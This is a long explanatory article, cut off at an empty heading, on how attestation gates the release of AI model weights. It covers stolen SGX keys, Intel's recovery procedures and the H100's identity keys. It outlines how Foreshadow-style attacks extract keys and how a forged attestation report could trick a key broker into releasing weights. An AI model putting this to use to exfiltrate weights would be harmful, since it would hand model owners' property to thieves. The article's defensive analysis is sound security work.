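# What SGX attestation key breaks imply for attesting AI accelerators

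## How attestation controls the release of model weights

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for keeping data secret while a processor works on it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt the data before computing with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read the decrypted copy in memory. For a large AI model, that copy includes the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's permission or safeguards.

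The risk is greatest when a model runs on somebody else's machine. Most AI companies avoid this by serving the model from infrastructure they have chosen, which requires customers to send their data in. Some customers would rather keep their data on their own machines. In June 2026, NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs (the accelerator chips on which most large models run), published a reference architecture for these customers. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to it explains that a hosted service protects the developer's weights, running openly released weights on the customer's own server protects the customer's data, and confidential computing is supposed to protect both. The developer sends encrypted weights to a machine it does not control and releases the decryption key after remote attestation, in which the machine uses a signed report to show that it is genuine and correctly configured.

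Cryptographic methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, these methods are not yet mature enough for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted somewhere during inference, and the hardware has to protect them there.

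### What the hardware protects, and from whom

The guarded place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operating system and operator cannot access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. Intel's SGX, the oldest of the designs relevant here, isolates part of a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. Its successors, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM, and encrypt its memory with keys that the host's software never holds. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) attributes the shift to confidential VMs to SGX's difficult programming model, poor compatibility with existing software and performance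 overhead.

A GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, so a confidential VM alone does not protect the weights once they are sent to the GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from the H100 onwards, have a confidential mode that shuts the host out of GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes newer Blackwell systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. According to Intel's attestation service documentation, trust in the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE, which first verifies the GPU and then manages the data going to it. A genuine GPU therefore does not protect the weights if the VM using it is an impostor.

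NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists as adversaries a host administrator who reads the VM's memory, a thief who takes weights off the disk, and more generally anyone with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre who works through the platform's normal controls. It also lists threats the design does not address. The operator can still switch the machine off, attackers can still exploit bugs in the inference code, and a corrupt administrator of the key-release service can still do harm. Side channels (indirect traces such as timing, from which an attacker infers secrets) and physical attacks are out of scope.

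*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential clusters, excludes physical attacks by assuming that whoever racks and cables the machine will not probe its memory bus or swap its memory modules. In a public cloud, that is usually the same company that runs the host software, so the design trusts the company with the hardware but not with the host software. Schambach and colleagues include memory probing among the attacks their system should withstand, a protection NVIDIA does not promise.

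The exclusion is awkward for the most valuable models. The research institute RAND defines five security levels for weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to stop theft by state-backed groups and the most capable nations. RAND's conditions include protection against physical attack, but NVIDIA's self-hosted design puts the server on the customer's premises. The customer must not see the weights, yet its staff have physical access to the hardware.

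### The keys and certificates behind a report

An attestation report is a signed statement of a device's hardware, firmware and configuration. Intel calls its version a quote. The device signs the report with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of a piece of firmware, software or configuration | Someone alters one line of the VM's kernel, and the hash no longer matches the approved one |
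| Attestation key | The private key that signs attestation reports | An H100 generates one when it boots and signs its reports with it |
| Endorsement key | A device-unique private key, certified by the maker, that vouches for the attestation key or signs reports itself | Intel's PCK certifies the attestation key on one particular processor; AMD's VCEK signs reports directly |
| Certificate chain | A series of signed statements, each certifying the next public key, that starts from the maker's root key | Intel's root certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies the PCK of one processor |
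| Sealing key | A device-bound key with which an SGX enclave encrypts data for storage | An enclave saves a database to disk, and the same program on another processor cannot open the file |
| Revocation | A maker's announcement that verifiers must stop trusting a certificate, published as a list (CRL) or answered on request (OCSP) | NVIDIA's status service answers "revoked" for one GPU's certificate, and verifiers reject that GPU's reports |

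Researchers have extracted attestation keys and sealing keys from SGX processors more than once, so the difference between the two has practical consequences.

### One release, step by step

Two services control the machine's access to the weights. The verifier checks attestation reports. The key broker holds the decryption key for the weights and releases it once the verifier accepts the machine's report. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events, and the other sources explain the cryptography.

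1. The model owner builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights, and writes a release policy that lists the acceptable measurements and hardware states. The key and the policy go to the key broker. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary storage.

2. The operator of the server puts the GPU into confidential mode and starts the image. The hardware hashes the firmware, kernel and initial file system before the guest operating system begins to run, so a tampered system cannot hide its own measurement.

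3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for this occasion only. The VM has to bind its evidence to that number, which stops the operator from replaying a report that the machine produced last month, before somebody altered it.

4. The VM obtains the CPU report. With Intel TDX, as Schambach and colleagues explain, it first gets an unsigned description of itself from Intel's TDX module and passes this to the Quoting Enclave, a separate program on the same host. That program signs with the attestation key, which the processor's PCK has certified. The Quoting Enclave is itself an SGX enclave, so TDX depends on SGX's signing machinery even on a server whose owner has no other use for SGX.

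5. The VM sends a nonce to the GPU as well and receives a second report, signed by the GPU's own attestation key. A device identity key embedded in the chip certifies that key, and NVIDIA's certificates lead from there up to its root.

6. The verifier follows both chains to their roots, asks whether the maker has revoked any certificate on the way, and checks the signatures and the nonce. It then compares measurements. For the GPU it reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches the matching reference manifests (files in which NVIDIA lists the measurements a correct device should report), and goes through them value by value. A single mismatch is enough for rejection.

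7. The key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report also carries a public key that the TEE created for this session. The broker encrypts the weights key with it, and only the holder of the matching private key can open the reply.

8. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and begins to accept requests.

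The model owner judges the machine, which may be on another continent, from two signed files and never inspects it directly.

Attestation is also only one of the controls on releasing the weights. For convenience, the model owner may use as its broker a key-management service in its account with the cloud company that hosts the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who took over the owner's administrator account could then edit the release policy, grant himself access and decrypt the weights without presenting an attestation report. The owner can instead run the broker on its own machine or inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for the top two security levels as effectively forcing the owner to run it inside the TEE. An attacker can also exploit an outdated policy. If the owner retires a VM image because of a security flaw but leaves its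 measurement on the approved list, an attacker can launch that image on genuine hardware, pass every check without forging a report, and then break in through the flaw.

### Why a stolen signing key is worse than stolen data

The device signs its report *m* with a private key *sk*, producing the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The verifier uses the public key *pk* to compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true for any signature made with *sk* over *m*, regardless of which chip made it or where. On an intact device, the hardware lets *sk* sign only what the device has really measured, so a valid signature is evidence of those measurements. Once somebody copies *sk* to a laptop, the laptop's owner can sign any *m* they like and the signature will still verify.

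Suppose an attacker has the private keys to sign both reports. He asks for the weights, receives the nonce, and copies it into reports that list the approved measurements. He adds his own public key and signs. The verifier finds valid chains, a fresh nonce and the expected values. The broker then encrypts the weights key to the attacker's public key, and he decrypts the model on an ordinary computer with no protected memory. The nonce doesn't prevent this because it shows only that a report is recent, not where it came from. The attacker can probably get the encrypted weights too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell designers to assume that the attacker controls the storage, and a dishonest customer with a self-hosted server already has the files. That customer would also pass the broker's check on who is asking.

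An attacker who reads the memory of one TEE gets what that TEE held, and one who extracts a sealing key can open the files that enclaves sealed on that device. Both losses can be severe, since a single server may hold a complete copy of a model, but they are limited to what the machine handled. A stolen endorsement key can come from a second-hand processor that never handled a victim's data. Until the maker revokes the certificate and verifiers act on the revocation, the stolen key endangers every model owner whose verifier accepts that type of device, including owners whose models do not exist yet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the private key at the root of attestation has not leaked. A provider that buys its chips from Intel and NVIDIA cannot guarantee this alone.

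### Who uses confidential GPUs, and for what

Companies use attestation for two purposes, and their announcements often don't distinguish between them. One is to hide users' prompts from the company hosting the model. The user's software checks the attestation report before it sends the prompt. The other is to hide the weights from whoever runs the server, so the model owner checks the report before releasing them. A system can offer either protection without the other. A false report exposes a user's prompts only until someone notices, but it can trick a model owner into releasing the whole model in one transaction, with no way to get it back.

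Most of the publicly documented services protect prompts. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts a prompt so that only an attested inference server can read it. Cohere, a Canadian AI laboratory, runs an encrypted version of its Model Vault service, and its *Security Model* states the aim that no party to a request, including Cohere, can read prompts or responses in plain form. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts Apple, Google and Meta among the companies with similar private inference systems in production. Apple is now expanding its system, Private Cloud Compute, to NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA lists the expansion among its customer projects.

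Protecting weights is the newer business. NVIDIA calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers. It lists Dell and SpaceXAI as customers protecting model weights and enterprise data on customers' premises, and the speech company Deepgram as doing the same for its voice models and the audio they process. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal for developers of frontier models who want to run on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres while managing the software themselves. The Chinese news portal Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that Cohere plans to build it into Model Vault and that Google Cloud is extending support to one of its largest GPU systems. Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing more broadly.

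Confidential computing used to slow GPUs enough to discourage its use, but on current hardware this is mostly no longer true. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference on Blackwell GPUs, and 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Configuration matters a great deal, and they saw penalties of 30 to 40% with unmodified software. Schambach and colleagues measured penalties of 35 to 63% when running a small model on the older H200.

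The largest laboratories have said more about the protections they want than about the ones they use. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported that OpenAI proposed in 2024 to keep weights encrypted until they reach the GPU and to let only authorised GPUs decrypt them. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs also presents a design and makes no claim about Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more conventional controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In October 2026 Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security to its public goals because its own data centres and bare-metal deployments are growing. The published goals do not mention confidential computing, though Anthropic redacts parts of them to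 avoid informing attackers.

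## Stolen SGX keys, 2018 to 2024, and how Intel restored trust

Several times between 2018 and 2023, researchers used software alone to read secret keys out of SGX processors, and Intel patched the processors and replaced the keys. This history is a good guide to which keys a chip maker can replace after a theft, how long that takes, and what remains exposed afterwards.

### Where the keys come from

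Intel burns two secrets unique to each SGX processor into its fuses, on-chip elements that can be set only once. The root provisioning key supports attestation, and the root sealing key supports encrypted storage. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, a news report that draws on older SGX documentation, Intel keeps a copy of the root provisioning key in a protected data centre but no copy of the root sealing key. Ordinary software never has access to either secret, and enclaves request keys that the processor derives from them.

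The PCK, Intel's endorsement key, is one of the derived keys. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a guide for users of a secure-computing platform, explains that Intel keeps the root provisioning keys to support attestation. Intel can therefore derive the same PCK as the processor, so it knows which public key to certify.

The PCK certifies the attestation key, which the Quoting Enclave uses to sign reports. To keep that key across restarts, the Quoting Enclave stores it on disk, encrypted with a sealing key. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) explains that a sealing key depends on the processor and on either a hash of the enclave's code or the identity of its developer. Another developer's enclave therefore cannot decrypt the attestation key, even on the same processor.

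This arrangement lets anyone who steals the Quoting Enclave's sealing key decrypt a file on the disk and obtain the attestation key.

| Key | Where it comes from | What a thief could do with it | Can Intel replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root provisioning key | Fuses, with a copy at Intel | Derive the processor's PCK for any patch level | No |
| Root sealing key | Fuses, with no copy at Intel | Attack the processor's sealing keys at their source | No |
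| PCK | Derived from the root provisioning key and the patch level | Certify attestation keys of the thief's own making | Yes, with a patch |
| Attestation key | Kept on disk in a file that the Quoting Enclave seals | Sign false attestation reports | Yes |
| Sealing key | Derived from the processor's secrets, the patch level and the enclave's identity | Open and rewrite the enclave's stored files | For new files only |

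### Foreshadow and SGAxe: two thefts by software

Two research teams independently discovered the Foreshadow attack and reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other in January 2018 (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, *Foreshadow*, 2018). The attack uses speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by running instructions before determining whether they should run. If they should not have run, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, the small, fast memory next to each core.

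A program outside an enclave that tries to read the enclave's memory normally gets a dummy value. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, describe how to get the real value instead, one byte at a time:

1. The attacker brings the secret into the cache, where enclave data is unencrypted. An attacker who controls the operating system can do this without running the enclave, because the instruction that swaps a page of enclave memory back in also decrypts the whole page into the cache.

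2. The attacker marks that page as absent and then tries to read it. The read fails, but it fails before the step that would have substituted the dummy value. For a moment the processor passes the real byte to the instructions that follow.

3. Those instructions use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose one of 256 slots in an array and load it. The processor then discards their results, but the chosen slot stays in the cache.

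4. The attacker times how long each slot takes to load. The fast one reveals the byte.

Repeating this yields the enclave's entire memory. The basic attack needs neither administrator rights nor a mistake in the enclave's code. It worked on the Quoting Enclave even though Intel's own experts had written that enclave, nobody had found an obvious flaw in it, and it erased sensitive data as soon as it could.

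The consequences depended on whose sealing key the researchers took. With an ordinary enclave's key, they could decrypt its stored files, change them and re-encrypt them with a valid integrity code. The enclave could not detect the change and kept using the altered data. With the Quoting Enclave's key, they obtained the attestation key and could sign a report for any measurement they liked. The online service that Intel ran at the time to check reports for verifiers approved the forgeries, although the code they described was running outside SGX and under the researchers' full control. Attestation usually comes just before two parties set up an encrypted connection, so a forger could also intercept that connection and read every secret the remote party sent.

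Intel patched the flaw and revoked the stolen attestation keys. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) extracted new ones from a fully updated machine that Intel rated as trusted. Earlier attacks had leaked data from small buffers inside the processor, so Intel had advised operating system makers to overwrite those buffers. CacheOut got around this by forcing the victim's data out of the cache and into a buffer that the operating system had already overwritten. The version aimed at SGX's keys is called SGAxe.

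Van Schaik and colleagues also set up a Twitter bot that signed reports for anyone who tweeted at it, letting people pass SGX attestation without an SGX machine. The bot was partly a joke, but it is the clearest public demonstration that a signing key works just as well away from its original chip. The researchers knew of no malicious use of either attack, but noted that neither leaves traces in ordinary logs, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody tried.

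### Why a stolen EPID key was hard to trace

When a key leaks, someone has to work out which key it was, and SGX's original attestation scheme made this difficult on purpose. Intel used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) so that websites checking a laptop's report could not recognise the laptop again.

In an EPID group, each processor *i* holds its own private key *sk*ᵢ, but the whole group shares one public key *gpk*. To check a signature *s* on a report *m*, a verifier computes Verify(*gpk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true if any member of the group signed *m*. The verifier learns that a genuine Intel processor signed the report, but not which one.

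A forger benefits from the same anonymity. Van Bulck and colleagues pointed out that a single leaked key could serve any number of fake SGX machines, and that verifiers could not tell these machines from real ones until Intel revoked the key. They therefore argued that one leaked key put the trustworthiness of all of SGX in doubt.

Intel later offered a second scheme based on ECDSA, an ordinary digital signature algorithm, in which each processor has its own PCK certificate. Intel's orientation guide to the scheme gives several reasons for it. Some organisations did not want to outsource trust decisions to a third party, some distributed applications worked better without a single point of verification, and some environments had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy. The design also makes reports traceable, though that was not the main reason for it. Each report leads back to one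 processor's certificate, so a verifier can notice the same processor apparently running in forty places, and Intel can revoke that one certificate.

The ECDSA scheme is now the only one that Intel supports for SGX. It gives up some privacy, which matters much less for servers in a data centre than it did for personal computers. But it doesn't make forgery harder, and the certificate helps only if somebody sees enough forged reports to become suspicious. A thief who uses the key once, to obtain one valuable secret, gives verifiers very little to notice.

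### TCB recovery, step by step

Revoking keys one at a time would not have been enough after Foreshadow or SGAxe, because anyone with an affected processor could have extracted another. Intel had to stop trusting all unpatched processors while continuing to trust patched ones. It does this through a procedure called TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for an enclave to be secure, including the processor's circuits, its microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update) and Intel's own enclaves.

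Each updatable component has a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a security flaw. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a talk by an Intel engineer, explained how the keys depend on that number. In simplified form, the key for version *v* is

*K*ᵥ = *F*(*root*, *v*),

where *root* is a secret in the processor and *F* is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A thief who steals *K*₅ cannot work back to *root*, and so cannot compute *K*₆. An unpatched processor cannot obtain *K*₆ either, because the hardware does not hand out keys for versions newer than its own.

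A recovery then goes as follows:

1. Intel releases new microcode with a higher version number. For some flaws, the operating system can load it on a running server, after which the operator shuts down all enclaves and restarts them. For others, the manufacturer of the machine has to build the microcode into a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and the operator has to install it and reboot.

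2. The patched processor derives a new PCK and new sealing keys. Under EPID, the machine also had to register a new attestation key with Intel. Under the current scheme, the operator fetches a new PCK certificate.

3. Intel publishes new verification data, signed files that list which versions of each component count as secure on each type of processor.

4. Verifiers start to use the new data. An unpatched machine's status changes from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate", and a verifier with a strict policy rejects it. Reports signed with a key stolen before the patch fail too, because that key belongs to the old version.

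Even a patched machine's attestation result may carry a caveat. Some fixes work fully only when the operator turns off hyper-threading, a feature that lets two programs share one core, and Intel's attestation guidance assigns a separate status to machines that have it on. Other fixes belong in the enclave's own code, and a verifier cannot tell from Intel's data whether the developer has made them.

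ÆPIC Leak, made public on 9 August 2022, shows how long the four steps can take. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues found in *ÆPIC Leak* that certain reads from a processor's interrupt controller returned leftover data from the path between two levels of cache. Because the processor returned this data directly, the attack needed no timing measurements. It required administrator rights, and cloud companies' software generally keeps customers' virtual machines from accessing the relevant registers. These restrictions protect a cloud company from its tenants, but they leave an enclave exposed to the cloud company and anyone else who controls the machine.

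Borrello and colleagues read enclave memory at about 335 bytes a second with a 92% success rate. They then attacked Intel's official Quoting Enclave as it opened the file containing its EPID key. They took the sealing key, decrypted the file themselves, and confirmed from its built-in integrity check that the sealing key was correct. They wrote that one up-to-date machine would be enough to break trust in SGX everywhere until Intel replaced the keys, and that such an attack might also break TDX, whose attestation relies on SGX. Breaking TDX would undermine the CPU report on a confidential GPU server with an Intel CPU.

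The researchers had told Intel about the flaw in December 2021. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of SGX attacks better known as SGX.Fail, Intel first planned to complete the recovery on 7 March 2023, seven months after publication, and later moved the date up to 29 November 2022. Popular servers and desktops were still not covered until January 2023. For at least sixteen weeks, anyone could download the attack code, buy an affected computer, and extract keys from a machine that Intel's service still accepted. Intel also delayed enforcing an earlier set of fixes. It had planned to start on 19 July 2022 but postponed this after some products had problems with the updates, and its latest target date was 18 April 2023 (Intel, 2022).

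Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, published Downfall on 8 August 2023, a year after ÆPIC Leak, and showed that it could also expose sealing keys. It affected many more processors, including many of the Xeon server chips that cloud companies use, and on an unpatched machine even a program without special rights could steal data. Downfall was under embargo for nearly twelve months before publication, so Intel knew about it while operators were still recovering from ÆPIC Leak. During that time, Intel's service rated machines with this serious flaw as "UpToDate", because that status can only mean that a machine has the fixes Intel has released.

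Intel improved the procedure for Downfall by publishing the new verification data on the day of disclosure and letting verifiers request it with an "early" option. Previously, an application that relied on Intel's service had to wait for Intel's enforcement date or improvise its own restrictions.

The early data is still optional. A verifier that does not request it gets the new data only twelve months after disclosure, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*. For example, Intel disclosed a group of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, and its standard data will reflect the fixes on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier on the default setting can accept a TDX machine that lacks the fixes. Intel says it allows this grace period because immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of a service's users before they had time to update. That concern is reasonable for a service with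 millions of customers on their own computers, but a model owner who releases weights to a few dozen servers has much less reason to wait and would lose much more if one were compromised.

Recoveries have also become routine. Intel's recovery in February 2026 was number 21, and five took place within two years. Verifiers therefore have to maintain their policies continually, and Intel sometimes gets the data wrong. In 2025, Intel admitted that its early data had been stricter than intended and had required a BIOS update on machines that should have needed only a simpler one.

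### What a recovery cannot repair

TCB recovery changes which reports verifiers accept afterward. It does not protect secrets that leaked from an enclave before the patch, and old sealed files remain exposed.

The second problem comes from a deliberate choice to let newer versions derive the sealing keys of older ones. Anati explained that this lets enclaves move their data across. Without it, every enclave would lose its stored data each time the processor was patched. An unpatched processor can also still derive its own old keys, and nobody can force its owner to install the patch. An owner who has kept a copy of an old sealed file can leave the machine unpatched, disconnect it from the network, and attack the file at any time.

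*How Stuff Gets eXposed* divides an attack of this kind into two phases. In the first, the attacker obtains a secret using a vulnerable machine that still passes attestation, and the enclave seals the secret to disk. This takes little skill, since the attacker only follows the normal setup instructions, but it must happen before verifiers start rejecting the machine. In the second phase, the attacker extracts the secret from the sealed file. This is difficult, but it has no deadline and requires no further contact with the verifier.

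The same sequence would work against encrypted model weights if the server's software sealed the weights key to disk. The attacker could obtain the sealed key during the grace period and unseal it a year later. By then the model owner could have tightened the policy and changed the key for future releases, but the attacker would already have files that the old key decrypts.

### How slowly the patches arrived

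SGX.Fail examined whether Intel's updates protected real deployments in time. It catalogued the public attacks on SGX by what each one leaked, which processors it affected, and whether Intel or the enclave's developer had to fix it. It then measured how long popular hardware vendors took after public disclosure to release BIOS updates fixing six common vulnerabilities.

The vendors took almost two months on average to deliver fixes. The researchers also give a range of 37 to 329 days. These figures are presumably averages for particular vendors or flaws, because *How Stuff Gets eXposed* notes that some products received the fix before disclosure. Other products waited several months, and some never received it.

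These figures measure when a patch became available for download. Operators then had to test it, install it and reboot their machines, so the real exposure lasted longer. But the survey included consumer hardware, whose owners rarely update a BIOS, and Intel can now deliver some fixes through the operating system. A company that runs a modern AI data centre should be able to do better than the survey's average, though it still has to wait for its server manufacturer to release BIOS updates.

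Because of the delays, developers had to either reject out-of-date machines and lose users who had no patch to install, or accept those machines and give up much of the protection SGX was supposed to provide. An application that accepts out-of-date machines also accepts forged reports signed with keys from those machines, so an attack that Intel fixed years ago may still work against it.

When a processor's servicing period ends, Intel stops providing updates to the general market, although it may offer extended servicing for a fee. The verification data then includes a notice that the period has ended, and the verifier has to decide whether to keep trusting a chip that may never receive another fix.

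### The fused keys: the 2024 read-out

Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall all exposed keys that the processor had derived from its root secrets, so Intel could respond by having the processor derive new ones. On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had read out the root provisioning key itself and had also compromised the root sealing key. Later attacks on the memory bus also exposed derived keys, and Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) treats those attacks as out of scope.

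Ermolov had spent about seven years studying the protected parts of Intel's processors. Heise online reported that he extracted the key from a low-cost Celeron that Intel had discontinued several years earlier. He had physical access to the machine and used a series of known flaws to reach a debugging mode that Intel normally reserves for hardware developers under contract. *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* (Lauverjat, 2024), an analysis written for a company that has sold SGX-based AI services, traces the leak to a microcode flaw that failed to clear the two fused keys properly after use.

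Intel (2024) played down the finding three days later, on 29 August. It said that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked the latest fixes, and that the manufacturers had not locked the firmware as Intel recommends. The flaws affected four old product lines, of which only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh support SGX, and they did not affect TDX. Most importantly, the key Ermolov had extracted was encrypted. An attacker would have to break that encryption to use the key, which, according to Intel, would then apply only to the individual system under attack.

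Lauverjat reports that Ermolov agrees about the encryption. Lauverjat writes that academic researchers who studied Intel's patents concluded that a further key, the global wrapping key, encrypts the fused secrets. This key is built into the processor's circuits, where reading it with laboratory equipment would be far harder than reading the fuses, but it is the same in every chip made from the same manufacturing mask. If someone found a software flaw that exposed it, the encryption would no longer protect the fused keys in any of those chips, although an attacker would still have to read the fuses of each chip he wanted to impersonate. Lauverjat concludes that the finding is a real weakness that nobody can currently exploit, and that the lost margin of safety is permanent because Intel cannot change the fused keys.

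That permanence makes the Celeron case the nearest SGX parallel to a key held in a GPU's fuses. Intel's documentation lists the key fuses and the processor's circuits as the parts of the TCB that nobody can change after manufacture. An attacker with the unencrypted root provisioning key could compute the PCK for every security version, including those Intel has not yet released. He could pass off his laptop's processor as fully patched after each recovery, and Intel's only remedy would be to revoke that processor's certificates. An H100's identity also rests on a key embedded in the chip. If an attacker extracted such a key from the fuses, a firmware update could fix the vulnerability he had used but could not replace the key.

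Intel is right that a decrypted key would apply only to one system, but this limit does little to protect a remote verifier, because a forger needs only one system's key.

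## How an NVIDIA H100 proves its identity

NVIDIA burns a private key into the fuses of every H100 during manufacture. This device identity key certifies the GPU's attestation key, just as the PCK certifies the attestation key on an Intel processor. NVIDIA cannot replace a stolen identity key with an update, because the key is part of the chip. People sometimes incorrectly describe it as "held in firmware".

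NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives the fullest account. The researchers added logging to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted calls from NVIDIA's closed libraries, and compared the results with the company's patents. They could see the messages entering and leaving an H100 but not the firmware running inside it, so they inferred parts of their account.

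### From power-on to trusted firmware

Besides the cores that do the AI computation, the H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip. Three of them are central to its security:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, from read-only code inside the chip.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU, manages its resources and exchanges commands with the driver.
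- SEC2, a security processor, decrypts and verifies incoming data and erases memory. According to Gu and colleagues, it probably also produces the attestation reports.

At each stage of the boot, one component checks the next component's signature before letting it run. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on the company's developer forum, and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the messages involved. Together with the IBM and Ohio State analysis, they give this sequence:

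1. On boards that have one, a separate security controller made by Microchip checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, which nobody can alter after manufacture, checks it again.

2. NVIDIA's driver, running in the confidential VM, unpacks two firmware images for the GSP and places them in unprotected system memory. One is a small loader and the other is the main firmware.

3. The driver sends the FSP the loader's address, a hash, an RSA public key and a signature.

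4. The FSP makes its own copy of the loader, verifies the signature and starts it.

5. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.

6. The GSP starts SEC2. This handover happens inside the chip, where outsiders cannot observe it.

In step 3 the driver supplies both the signature and the key for checking it. The check is worthless unless the FSP also verifies that the key belongs to NVIDIA. Presumably the FSP compares the key with a value built into the chip, but the kernel documentation does not describe this.

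Secure boot prevents a host administrator from installing their own firmware, but an old version with a known bug also has a valid NVIDIA signature. Although NVIDIA can block revoked firmware with fuse settings, the model owner still needs the attestation report to find out which version is running.

### What is in the fuses, and what firmware can reach

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, describes the identity key as the private half of an elliptic-curve key pair unique to each GPU. NVIDIA keeps the public half and destroys all its copies of the private half during manufacture. Intel, by contrast, keeps its processors' root provisioning keys in a protected data centre. Someone who broke into NVIDIA should therefore find no store of identity keys to steal. However, copies evidently exist for a time in the factory, and customers have to trust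 NVIDIA to destroy them.

The attestation key is not in the fuses. The GPU computes it at each full reset by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. In simplified form,

(*sk*, *pk*) = KeyGen(*F*(*secret*, *h*)),

where *h* stands for the firmware measurements and *F* is a one-way function. The identity key then signs *pk*, which produces the attestation certificate. The same firmware always yields the same attestation key, so the key survives a reset even though the GPU does not need to store it. Different firmware yields a different key.

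Firmware does run the GPU's end of the encrypted session with the driver, and a rewritable memory chip on the card stores the setting that turns on confidential mode. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, the same chip holds the public half of the identity key, which is useless to a forger. NVIDIA says the private signing key in its newer Blackwell GPUs is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

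Some part of the chip still has to use the private key to sign each new attestation certificate, and public sources disagree about which part does the attestation work. Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access the identity key, and they also attribute the reports to SEC2, largely based on NVIDIA's patents. They note that the 2023 talk attributed the attestation work to the FSP. The talk's diagrams of the H100 show the FSP, the GSP and the identity-key fuses but not SEC2, which appears only in the diagram of the older Ampere generation. The NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread said instead that a part of the GSP's firmware reserved for attestation signs the messages.

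Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA moved functions between engines as the architecture evolved. They argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not affect security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That argument is reasonable for a user who already trusts everything in the boundary, but the choice matters for judging how the key might leak. If updatable firmware can read the key, a single bug in that firmware could expose a secret that no update can replace. If only the boot ROM or a dedicated circuit can read it, an attacker needs a flaw in the hardware or the ROM, or a physical attack on the chip. NVIDIA's statement about Blackwell suggests the second, safer arrangement, but no independent test has confirmed it.

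### Five certificates

The verifier never sees the private identity key. It sees a chain of five certificates that connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root:

| Certificate | What it certifies | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key, with a signature from the device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The public half of the device identity key | The GPU |
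| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that signs device identity certificates | The driver |
| Model | An intermediate authority, apparently for one GPU model | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority, which signs its own certificate | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

Without the substitution in the last row, a corrupt driver could supply a false root and a matching set of false certificates.

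Sources differ on how the device identity certificate reaches the verifier. Gu and colleagues say it comes from the GPU, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say the driver builds it from the stored public key. Nertney says a verifier can also request it from an NVIDIA service, using an identifier embedded in the chip. The route doesn't affect security, because the verifier always checks NVIDIA's signature.

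The H100's certificate identifies one device, as in Intel's current scheme, so it lacks the anonymity that made stolen EPID keys hard to trace.

### What the report contains

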